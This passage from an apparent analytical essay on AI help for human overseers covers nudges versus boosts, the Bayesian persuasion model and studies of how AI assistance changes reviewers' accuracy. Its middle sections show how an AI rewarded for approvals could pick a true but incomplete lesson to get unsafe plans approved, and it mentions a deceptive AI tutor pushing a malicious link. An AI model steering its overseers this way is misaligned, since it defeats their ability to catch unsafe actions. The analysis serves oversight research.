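| Ward | Just before the posters | With the posters up | A week later, posters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | 44% | 55% | 61% |

The nudge had the larger immediate effect, about 36 percentage points against 21 for the boost. After the posters came down, compliance fell by 14 points in the nudge ward and rose slightly in the boost ward. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's reversibility test predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The last round had only 67 observations across all three wards, and the ward without posters had improved too. By the end, neither poster had a statistically significant effect compared with that ward. The boost's lasting effect is significant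 only when van Roekel and colleagues analyse its ward alone. Each treatment also had just one ward, and the observer could see which posters were on the wall.

Other comparisons have reached different conclusions. Van Roekel and colleagues cite Jacob Bradt's experiment on demand for flood insurance, in which a boost did worse than a nudge. They suggest that boosts may do better with professionals, who tend to have the ability and motivation to use them. In *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, Franklin and Folke (2019) tested nudges and boosts in two trials with 1,423 people in the United States and Serbia, and they treat the two approaches as potentially complementary.

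In a randomised trial summarised on RePEc, Hiroki Sasaki and colleagues tested ways to encourage Japanese rice farmers to reduce methane emissions by draining their fields for longer in mid-season. The control group got the local government's usual notice. Adding a social comparison (the nudge) had a clear effect on farmers who took part in community-based agriculture. Technical guidance that addressed farmers' worries about changing their methods (the boost) changed what they intended to do in future. Sasaki and colleagues recommend combining the two.

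In a longer trial in student dormitories, boosting worked better than nudging. Over 29 weeks, researchers nudged one group of students with a comparison to their neighbours' energy use and a savings pledge. They gave a second group a boost, using appliance stickers with codes that opened a new energy-saving tip each week, and gave a third group basic information. The boosted students used 6% less electricity than the third group, and the nudged students used 20% more. The difference between the boosted and nudged groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the third group.

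This evidence for boosts is weaker than it looks. The analysis covered only 65 students, and the researchers had no record of how much electricity each had used before the trial. The boosted group was already using significantly less in the first four weeks, when its members had seen only a few tips, so the groups may have differed from the start. The boosted students also didn't score significantly better on a test of energy-saving competence, though they had grown more confident.

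All the trials that measured behaviour were set up in a way that favours nudges, because the experimenters knew in advance what they wanted people to do. Nurses should always clean their hands, and the farmers and students also had a direction chosen for them. An overseer, however, should approve some of an AI's plans and reject others. A nudge helps the overseer only if its designer already knows which plans to approve, and a designer who reliably knew that would hardly need the overseer. The hospital trial is decent evidence that steering can move professionals quickly, but it can't show that an AI would move overseers in the right direction.

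### How large nudge effects are

Researchers also disagree about how large an effect nudges have. The dispute centres on a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, which drew on more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025). Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudging is effective and widely applicable, but they also found moderate publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't.

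Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with methods that correct for the missing studies and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) drew the more limited conclusion stated in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. This conclusion is probably safer, because an average near zero can hide some successes, and particular nudges may still work in particular places.

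Government trials suggest that nudges have a modest effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two nudge units, teams that design and test nudges for public bodies. The records covered 126 trials and 23 million people, including trials that were never published in a journal. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024) reports their finding that nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the units' own trials raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and small samples in the academic studies. The smaller effect was still reliable, and it may be well worth having from a letter that costs almost nothing, but it could be far too little for overseers. Another 1.4 points would bring the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the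 dangerous command to only 15%.

Effects can also shrink when a nudge moves from a trial to wider use. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 nudge trials with over 20 million participants and identified two factors that help explain why results vary: how motivated people already are, and substitution, in which a nudge towards one action draws people away from another. Substitution could be a problem for reviewers with little time, who may give a highlighted step nine extra attention at the expense of step four.

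Defaults appear to be stronger than most nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates their average effect at 0.58 standard deviations, against 0.27 for highlighting information. But the estimate for defaults is based on 14 results, its margin of error runs from 0.17 to 1.00, and the paper doesn't rule out publication bias in research on defaults. Real cases, such as the two pension plans with different default contributions, are better evidence that defaults matter.

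Small effects weaken the case for steering, but they also weaken one argument against it, because an AI that can barely influence overseers can't mislead them much. Relying on this would be risky, because the averages describe nudges that officials wrote once and sent to thousands of people, whereas an AI could tailor its nudges to each overseer and improve them with every response.

### Nudge plus and self-nudging

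"Nudge plus" combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect, which gives people more say while keeping some of the nudge's speed. Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge*, tested whether it could encourage diets with a smaller carbon footprint. Their online experiment with 3,074 people in the UK compared classic nudges with three tools meant to strengthen people's agency: a boost, a prompt to think, and nudge plus. As the title indicates, choices improved when people reflected before the nudge.

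For the engineer, nudge plus might begin with the question "Which of these steps would be hardest to undo?" The screen would move step nine to the top and preselect "hold" only after the engineer had answered, so the engineer would already have their own view to weigh against the nudge. A strict boost-only rule would still forbid this, because the new order and the default would steer the engineer towards one verdict. In practice, an engineer who is asked the same question forty times a day may also start typing "none" without looking, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

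The other compromise is self-nudging, which even a boost-only rule would allow. Herzog and Hertwig's examples include changing the notifications and defaults on one's own devices and storing tempting food out of reach. An overseer could choose in advance to see the AI's verdict only after recording their own. The engineer would read the plan, enter "reject", and then see that the AI recommends approval. They could reread the plan and change their mind, but their first verdict would stay on record. The company could then count how often the engineer and the AI disagree, how often the engineer switches to the AI's verdict, and how often switching turns out to be a mistake.

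This takes longer than accepting a verdict already on the screen, and a tired engineer will be tempted to switch the setting off. One remedy is to let engineers lock it on each morning for the rest of the day. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count training in such precommitment strategies as a boost. If the employer imposed the setting on everyone, it would no longer be self-nudging, though it might still be good policy.

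Much of the case for steering also supports self-nudging. Both are meant for fallible people, compensate by changing the setting in which they decide, and take little effort once in place. With self-nudging, though, overseers choose which way the setting pushes them. To choose well, they need to know their own weak points, and an AI could help by showing them, for example, how their refusal rate changes over a day. But if the AI also recommended which settings to choose, it could steer every later decision through that one recommendation.

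## The case that the distinction is too weak to serve as a rule

An AI that recommends settings for an engineer's self-nudging both builds the engineer's competence and steers the engineer. Critics of the distinction between nudges and boosts think help often does both. Some also deny that people can judge whether help is acceptable by its category. If they are right, a boost-only rule fails even where boosts work well, because it approves help based on its category.

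### Sims and Müller's charge of circularity

Sims and Müller (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference*, start from the complaint that behavioural policy is illiberal. Defenders of boosting answer that boosts are less open to this complaint than nudges. That answer depends on inferring that an intervention is permissible from the fact that it is a boost.

We can infer that an intervention is acceptable because it is a boost only if whatever makes it a boost also makes it acceptable, and if people can identify boosts without first deciding which interventions are acceptable. If they decide that first, "boosts are permissible" is true only by definition and can't justify anything. Sims and Müller examine two ways of distinguishing boosts from nudges, by paradigm examples and by causal mechanism, and conclude that neither yields a moral difference without assuming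 one. The help an AI might give with the database plan shows both problems.

Clear examples, such as a pension default for nudges and the probability tutorial for boosts, are not enough to classify other cases by resemblance, because a case can share features with both. An AI critique that reads "step nine deletes records that have no backup" resembles the default because it arrives at the moment of decision and favours one verdict, and it resembles the tutorial because it gives the engineer a fact to reason with. Someone has to decide which of these features counts. A neutral feature, such as arriving before the day's reviews begin, is easy to apply but has no moral weight, since a false lesson can also arrive early. If the chosen feature does have moral weight, such as respect for the engineer's judgement, applying it already requires the moral verdict that the classification was meant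 to support.

Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel distinguish boosts from nudges by mechanism, meaning how an intervention produces its effect, and identify the conditions each kind of policy needs to succeed. Their framework helps to judge which policy is more likely to bring about the intended behaviour, but a distinction can be good enough for that without settling any moral question. Mechanisms also look different at different levels of detail. The tree of counts that helps a doctor with the sepsis problem changes the display and leaves the doctor's skills alone, as a default does, but it also works through the doctor's own reasoning, as the tutorial does. Both descriptions are accurate. Preferring the second because reasoning deserves respect means using a moral judgement to pick the mechanism, which makes the argument circular again.

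Nudges and boosts could differ in their effects as much as the posters in the Dutch hospital seemed to, and we still couldn't tell from the category that a particular lesson was permissible.

*Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2018) argues that boosts, unlike nudges, need the person's cooperation, a difference that seems to avoid the circle. Someone who proposes a nudge therefore has to show that people are making a mistake, that the nudge leads to something better, and that the method doesn't spoil the gain. Someone who proposes a boost can leave those questions to the person who decides whether to learn. *Boosts* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2021) makes a similar point against the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who suggest in their book that no paternalistic policy is justified. On this view, boosts don't have to meet Rizzo and Whitman's demanding conditions about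 knowledge.

This answer is good where the learner bears the consequences. An experiment could settle whether an intervention works without the person's understanding, and the result is clearly relevant to consent. The answer is weaker for overseers, whose decisions mostly affect other people. An engineer may also understand a lesson, approve of it and take part without knowing what else the AI could have taught.

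### Sunstein and Bovens on overlapping categories

Sunstein has remarked that some of the best nudges are boosts. If he is right, a rule that forbids nudges and permits boosts would both forbid and permit some forms of help. An unclear boundary need not make the rule unusable, since the law also has to separate employees from contractors, and supporters could respond by listing the permitted forms of help. But they would then have to defend each item on the list separately.

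In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, a reply to ten papers on the ethics of nudging, Sunstein (2016) warns that "abstraction can be a trap", because a fair objection to default rules may not apply to warnings or reminders. Sunstein is addressing people who condemn all nudges, but the warning applies equally to people who approve of all boosts.

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, finds a deeper overlap in self-nudging, which Hertwig and his co-authors count as a boost. Hertwig's group also recommends longer family meals, which led children in one trial to eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens points out that the children haven't learned anything. The person who plans the meals has become better at feeding the family, but does so by nudging everyone else at the table. Serving dinner on smaller plates, a textbook nudge, would count as a boost on the same grounds. So whether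 something is a boost can depend on whose competence we consider. A manager who learns to sort the steps on a review screen by how hard they are to undo gains a skill, while the engineers who use the screen are nudged.

Bovens then argues that people who may nudge themselves may also authorise a spouse to do it, or choose an employer whose meal plan does it. Citizens may authorise an elected government to nudge them, provided that the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. By the same reasoning, a team of engineers could vote to let an AI preselect their verdicts and describe this as building their collective capacity. Defenders of a boost-only rule would have to allow that or explain why authorising an AI differs from setting a pause on one's own screen. They could answer that the engineer knows exactly what the pause will do, whereas the AI would choose a new nudge for every plan. But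 that answer rests on predictability and control, and calling the pause a boost adds nothing to it.

Hertwig and colleagues don't address this argument in their reply, but they do answer a broader complaint from Bovens. He holds that labels such as "nudge", "boost" and "nudge plus" exist because of academic marketing, and that no policy is morally superior just because it fits one of them. Hertwig and colleagues concede that labels can oversimplify, but argue that they stand for a coherent set of ideas, signal values and help policy makers navigate possible solutions. That is a reasonable defence of using the labels to guide the design of help, but Hertwig and colleagues don't defend using them to decide which help to permit.

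The exchange over breast cancer screening leaves more room for disagreement. Bovens discusses an infographic that follows 200 women. Four die of breast cancer without screening and three with it, but screening also leads three others to have treatment they didn't need. The National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, although its leaflet gives these main figures in words. Bovens suspects that the service feared a fall in attendance, and suggests that a health communicator might rightly "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". Hertwig and colleagues object that the graphic is incomplete. They also say it would be unwise to let a medical industry with vested interests, or planners who ignore differences in what people want, make this trade-off for patients. The second objection is persuasive for patients, but when an engineer checks fewer flagged plans after learning the statistics,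 customers bear the consequences.

### When better individuals produce worse results

Overseers usually work in groups, and a group can do worse when each of its members improves. In *Nudge, Boost, or Design*, Reijula, Kuorikoski and colleagues (2018) argue that research on both nudges and boosts concentrates on individual decisions and largely ignores how people interact. They say individual rationality is not always sufficient or necessary for a good collective outcome.

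An extreme example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in oversight. Two engineers review every plan, and a plan runs only if both approve it. Each catches 80% of unsafe plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, so 4% of unsafe plans get past both (0.2 × 0.2). An AI then teaches them both the same lesson. Each now catches 88%, but because they rely on the same check, they miss exactly the same plans. As a result, 12% of unsafe plans get through, three times as many as before, even though each engineer has become better at the job.

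Reijula and colleagues suggest that designing mechanisms and social norms can sometimes achieve more than nudging or boosting. A mechanism here is a set of rules for combining people's choices into a result. For instance, the company could require the two engineers to use different sources of evidence, or reward a reviewer who finds a fault that a colleague missed. It could also program the database to refuse any deletion without a tested backup, which would protect the records even if neither engineer had learned anything.

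Bovens makes a related point using Nick Chater and George Loewenstein's distinction between interventions on individuals and interventions on systems. Nudges and boosts both belong to the first group. Chater and Loewenstein argue that such measures tend to have modest effects and crowd out systemic ones, because politicians and business leaders like to hand responsibility back to individuals. A company could similarly train its reviewers to spot dangerous deletions to avoid limiting what its agents can delete. Hertwig and colleagues answer that boosting is no argument against seatbelt laws, and that people have to act collectively to fight for new laws.

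This reply deals, at least in principle, with the charge that boosting replaces structural change, but it doesn't solve the two-engineer problem. That problem doesn't change the distinction between nudges and boosts, but it means that showing a lesson improves each overseer isn't enough to show that it improves oversight.

### How a true lesson can steer

The objections so far concern classification and scope. A more troubling objection, supported by a model from economics, is that help can satisfy every condition for a boost and still steer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must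 report the full result honestly. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge reasons perfectly and knows that the investigation was designed to maximise convictions.

The same numbers apply to the engineer. Suppose the engineer has 100 plans to review, and 30 are safe. The engineer considers a wrong approval and a wrong rejection equally bad, and so approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no further information, every plan is 30% likely to be safe, so the engineer rejects all 100 and is right in 70 cases.

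Now an AI whose training rewards approvals offers a lesson. It teaches the engineer to check whether a plan makes a backup before deleting anything. All 30 safe plans do. So do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, but they save the backup to a disk that a later step wipes. The other 40 make no backup at all. For a plan that passes the check,

P(safe | pass) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

which is just enough for approval. A plan that fails is certainly unsafe. The engineer therefore approves 60 plans, half of them unsafe, and is right about the 30 safe plans and the 40 that failed. That makes 70 correct verdicts out of 100, exactly as many as the engineer got by rejecting everything.

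| What the engineer can check | Plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Whether the plan makes a backup | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A slightly stricter check that 29 unsafe plans pass | 59 | 29 | 71 |
| Whether the backup survives the plan | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The AI can't get more than 60 plans approved. If *x* unsafe plans pass along with the 30 safe ones, the engineer approves them only if 30 / (30 + *x*) is at least one half, so *x* can't exceed 30. Kamenica and Gentzkow derive the general limit from the fact that a rational person's beliefs must average out to the true rate. Here, 60 plans at 50% and 40 plans at 0% average 30%. The AI can't make the plans look safer on average than they are. But by making the engineer certain that 40 plans are unsafe, all of which the engineer would have rejected anyway, it can raise the engineer's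 confidence in the other 60 to the 50% needed for approval.

The backup lesson has the features of a boost. The engineer has learned something true, can still apply it next week with the AI switched off, accepted the lesson freely, and knows how often the check fails. It would also count as a boost under the reversibility test. But the AI chose this lesson over every other it could have given because it produces the most approvals. Adding one more question to the check, about where the backup goes, would have made every verdict correct.

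The engineer's score also doesn't show what changes for customers. When the engineer rejected everything, no unsafe plan ran. Now 30 unsafe plans run, along with 30 useful ones. The engineer counts the harm and the benefit as equal, but people whose records disappear may not.

A defender of boosts could object that a lesson that leaves accuracy at 70 hasn't built any real competence. But requiring an improvement would help little. In the third row of the table, the check lets through 29 unsafe plans instead of 30, so accuracy rises to 71 and the AI loses only one approval. The defender could then require the best lesson available, or one chosen for the engineer's purposes and not the AI's. Either requirement would exclude the backup lesson. But the first depends on what other lessons the adviser could have given and the second on the adviser's aims, and neither can be determined from the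 lesson itself. Building good aims into the definition of a boost also brings back the circularity that Sims and Müller describe.

On one widely held definition, the AI hasn't manipulated the engineer. Sunstein reports that philosophers have generally come to call an action manipulative if it subverts people's capacity for rational deliberation, and the backup lesson depends on that capacity. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, identifies a kind of manipulation that this definition misses. Parmer argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges trigger are good ones. Designers can therefore manipulate people by relying on them to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. The backup lesson works this way, because an engineer who reasoned badly might reject some of the plans that passed,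 and the AI would get fewer approvals.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The example assumes that the AI commits to the check in advance and can't distort or hide the results. Without that constraint, the AI could declare every plan "passed", and an engineer who understood its aim would ignore the declarations and keep rejecting every plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any other communication game, so 60 approvals is the most the AI can get from a rational engineer. They think the assumption is realistic in several settings, such as drug trials, whose designs researchers must register before they gather data.

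Teaching also gives a persuader the commitment that the persuasion model requires, because once the engineer has learned the check and applies it personally, the AI can no longer adjust the result for a particular plan. This commitment comes from the same durability that makes a boost attractive. By choosing which valid check to teach, an AI can influence every later review, whereas if it gave verdicts one at a time it would have to earn trust for each of them.

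The engineer in the example also knows that 30 of the 70 unsafe plans pass. If the engineer wrongly believes that hardly any do, the upper limit disappears. The AI could teach a looser check, which 60 of the unsafe plans pass, and the engineer would approve 90 plans and be right about only 40, far fewer than with no help. An engineer could make this mistake simply by hearing "every safe plan passes this check" and inferring that a plan which passes is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be the reason.

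The engineer benefits if the AI underestimates the engineer's standard for approval. Suppose the engineer secretly requires a 60% chance of safety. The backup check offers only 50%, so the engineer rejects everything. Robertson finds a similar result when the model is extended to a judge who feels losses more strongly than gains. A prosecutor who underestimates this aversion can't persuade the judge at all, but one who estimates it correctly still benefits, even if the aversion is strong.

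A stricter threshold helps even when the AI knows about it. If the engineer thinks a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the engineer should approve only plans that are at least 90% likely to be safe. At most 3 unsafe plans can then pass alongside the 30 safe ones, so the AI gets 33 approvals instead of 60. For a plan that could destroy a company's records, a threshold of 50% was always too low, and raising it is much easier than teaching the engineer a new skill.

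Finally, the engineer has no second source of information. A plan that passes the backup check is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so even a little more information would help, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out about the judge. Suppose a colleague has a test that clears every safe plan and exposes half of the unsafe plans that passed the first check. The engineer would then approve 45 plans, 15 of them unsafe, and judge 85 of the 100 correctly. A second lesson from the same AI offers no such protection, because the AI could choose both lessons to serve the same goal. If the AI expects the colleague's test, it can also choose its first lesson with that test in mind.

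The example makes the strong assumption that the AI gains from approvals whether or not the plans are safe. An AI that shared the engineer's aims would teach the better check. Partly shared aims give less reassurance, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much information the persuader shares. A one-off model also leaves out other incentives that an adviser may have if it expects to work with the same engineer for years.

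### Judging each influence case by case

These critics don't agree on a replacement for the two categories, but several recommend examining each influence along with its setting and aims. Bovens wants moral evaluation to consider the details of a policy in the environment where it operates. Sunstein asks for "a high level of concreteness", and a survey he discusses gives this some support. Of the eight nudges put to 952 people in Sweden and the United States, six had majority support in both countries. Only a minority of Americans accepted the other two, which were both defaults. One made people organ donors unless they opted out, and the other added a climate fee to the price of a flight. Sunstein's explanation is that people don't want others to use their inertia to settle morally sensitive or expensive matters. If he is right, the respondents objected to particular uses of defaults and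 cared more about what was at stake than about the type of intervention.

Sunstein suggests choosing between a default and an active decision by comparing the burden of making decisions with the harm from errors. A default is then fine for forty spreadsheet formatting changes, where each decision is tedious and mistakes are easy to fix. Step nine calls for an active decision, because losing the records would be much worse than taking a minute of the engineer's time. Sunstein also endorses much of an analysis by Chris Mills, who argues that nudges threaten autonomy far less when opting out is easy and the people in charge guarantee publicity and transparency. A company could meet those conditions with a published rule that preselects "hold" for every plan containing a deletion. Case-by-case judgement might therefore permit this nudge and reject the backup lesson, the opposite of what a boost-only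 rule would do.

The aims of the influencer are much harder to assess. Sunstein thinks ethical objections to a nudge largely lose their force when its purpose is to help people reach their own goals, but only if people trust those who claim that purpose. Overseers lack that trust in an AI adviser. They can inspect a lesson's wording and the situation in which the AI gives it, and outside testers might compare it with other lessons the AI could have given, but none of them can simply look up why the AI chose it.

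Judging cases one at a time is also slow, and an AI can produce new help for every plan. A tired engineer who is supposed to judge forty plans can't also judge forty attempts to influence those judgements. Most cases will need some sort of rule, though it needn't be about boosts. A company could ask who selected a lesson, what the alternatives were, and whether anyone without a stake in approvals had compared them. The backup lesson would fail on the first question if the AI had chosen it alone, but might pass if an independent team had picked it as a first step and taught the engineer what it misses.

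## How different kinds of AI help change overseers' accuracy

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how different kinds of AI help affect people's accuracy on tasks like those overseers face, such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. They tested verdicts, explanations, quotations from the web, arguments for both sides, lists of candidate answers, and tasks broken into steps. Most of these aids changed overall accuracy very little, often because people did better where the AI was right but worse, or no better, where it was wrong.

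### How overall accuracy can hide lost corrections

The correction rate, or the share of the AI's misjudged cases that the overseer gets right, has a counterpart: the overseer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right. Shi and colleagues write the correction rate as *q*₀ and its counterpart as *q*₁. If the AI is right on a share *a* of all cases, then

Overall accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

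In one comparison, the AI was right on 65.3% of the items. People working alone were right on about 76% of those items and 36.7% of the items the AI got wrong, or 62.5% overall. People who saw a list of the AI's candidate answers were right on about 84% and 20.6%, or 61.7% overall. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but people who saw the list caught little more than half as many of the AI's mistakes.

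Both correction rates are far below the 80% assumed for the invented engineer. An AI tends to make its errors on the harder cases, so an overseer who catches only a third of those errors may still be working carefully.

As the AI improves, larger drops in the correction rate can leave overall accuracy unchanged. A gain of one point in *q*₁ offsets a loss of *a* / (1 − *a*) points in the correction rate. That is about 1.9 points if the AI is right 65.3% of the time, but 19 points if it is right 95% of the time. If a new review screen made the engineer one point more accurate on the 950 plans that the AI judges correctly, but cut the correction rate on the other 50 from 80% to 61%, the company's accuracy figures would stay the same.

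### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison between giving people a verdict and giving them evidence. The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, asked paid raters to judge whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Because the output always has the same parts, they could show raters some parts and hide others.

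The study used ten separate groups of raters, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a debate. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the unaided group on 67.3%.

When the AI was right, raters who saw its verdict with the reasoning and evidence were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, the same help cut their odds of a correct rating by about half. Adding the confidence score didn't fix this, even though the AI's confidence was low on all these sentences. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly worse where the AI was wrong. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so no form of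 help that included a verdict significantly improved overall accuracy.

Raters who saw the AI's predicted verdict relied on it too much, even though the screen told them that the information could be misleading and the verdict could be incorrect. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus made unaided raters somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it didn't fix this over-reliance.

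One group saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy was 73.3%, significantly better than the unaided group's. Where the AI was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with about 61.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This was the only form of help that improved accuracy where the AI was right and showed no sign of reducing it where the AI was wrong.

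In their abstract, Jain and colleagues conclude that showing just search results and evidence fosters more appropriate trust. Of two other groups of raters, one saw the debate and the other saw search results without selected quotations. Neither group differed significantly from unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the help. That suggestion doesn't undercut the conclusion about evidence, because the selected quotations changed what raters decided.

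This depends on the quotations being reasonably fair. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to find relevant evidence, and a program checked that each quotation matched its source word for word. They also point out that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI's verdict was wrong. An adviser biased toward a particular verdict could quote accurately but select only the passages that supported it, much as the AI in the persuasion example selected which true lesson to teach. The experiment doesn't test how raters would cope with such selective quotation.

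### Debate and arguments for both sides

Debate is meant to stop an AI from presenting only the evidence for its own side. It works only if true arguments tend to persuade people better than false ones. In Jain and colleagues' version, raters saw two outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were 64.9% accurate, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below unaided raters. Debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help people when the AI was right.

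This was a weak test of debate. It had only one round, and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with the next longest form of help, so many may have skipped it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with people told that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned an AI chatbot and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

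Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but anyone who had copied the AI's direct answers would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. However, people who read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern when weak AI models acted as judges, although those judges also became less accurate where the AI was right.

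Each of the study's 192 participants faced one question that the AI got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. This overall correction rate of 37.5% is lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the AI switched to the correct answer while talking to the participant. In another 12, the participant answered by mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. These participants exercised real oversight, but their methods might not work on a more capable AI that contradicts itself less often.

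People had much more time in the second study. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model whose answers were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each candidate word.

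This help encouraged people to check the answer themselves, but it didn't make them more accurate. The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 people to take part, those with the research questions did significantly worse. Experts judged that, whenever the AI's answer was wrong, at least one of its questions was likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the questions did. Both groups also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. People had seen the AI's argument before they began, and they may have looked mainly for evidence that fitted it.

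Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

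### Candidate answers and subtasks

AI help can also avoid pushing a single verdict by showing several possible answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI assistants. They offered help on only 191 of these, mostly those on which their AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The results below come from 122 of those, 46 of which the AI got right and 76 wrong.

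With "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose significantly, from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which wasn't a significant change, so there's no sign that the assistance lowered their correction rate. People still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. But accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance only if people would have done better alone, and here unaided people did slightly worse.

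Xu and colleagues also tested subtask delegation. The AI split each question into steps, answered them and asked people to help with any steps where it was less than 80% confident. It then combined everything into a final answer. This didn't significantly change accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that delegation caused less over-reliance because people didn't see the AI's answers. But they describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer to every step, so this explanation is doubtful.

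With subtask delegation, all 17 answers on deception were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI helper divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Koralus's question-asking AI could fail in the same way.

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) tested adapted versions of both methods on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on their 3,957 items. Each item received three ratings from people working alone, three from people with candidate answers and three from people with subtasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate answers and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks. The researchers tried to make the candidate answers less leading by showing up to three in random order and hiding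 the AI's confidence. In the table, the human verdict is the most common answer among the three ratings in each condition. The accuracy figures for items the AI got right are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Help | AI compared with | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
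| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, but the correction rate fell by more than 14 points. One task, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, was close to the engineer's job. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but this is a bad trade-off for an overseer whose main job is to stop dangerous plans.

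Showing several answers did little to make people consider the alternatives. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but the list included the right one, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a deception task and 16% on a task about which of two replies a user preferred. Raters couldn't see which answer the AI preferred, but the explanations may have made that answer more convincing.

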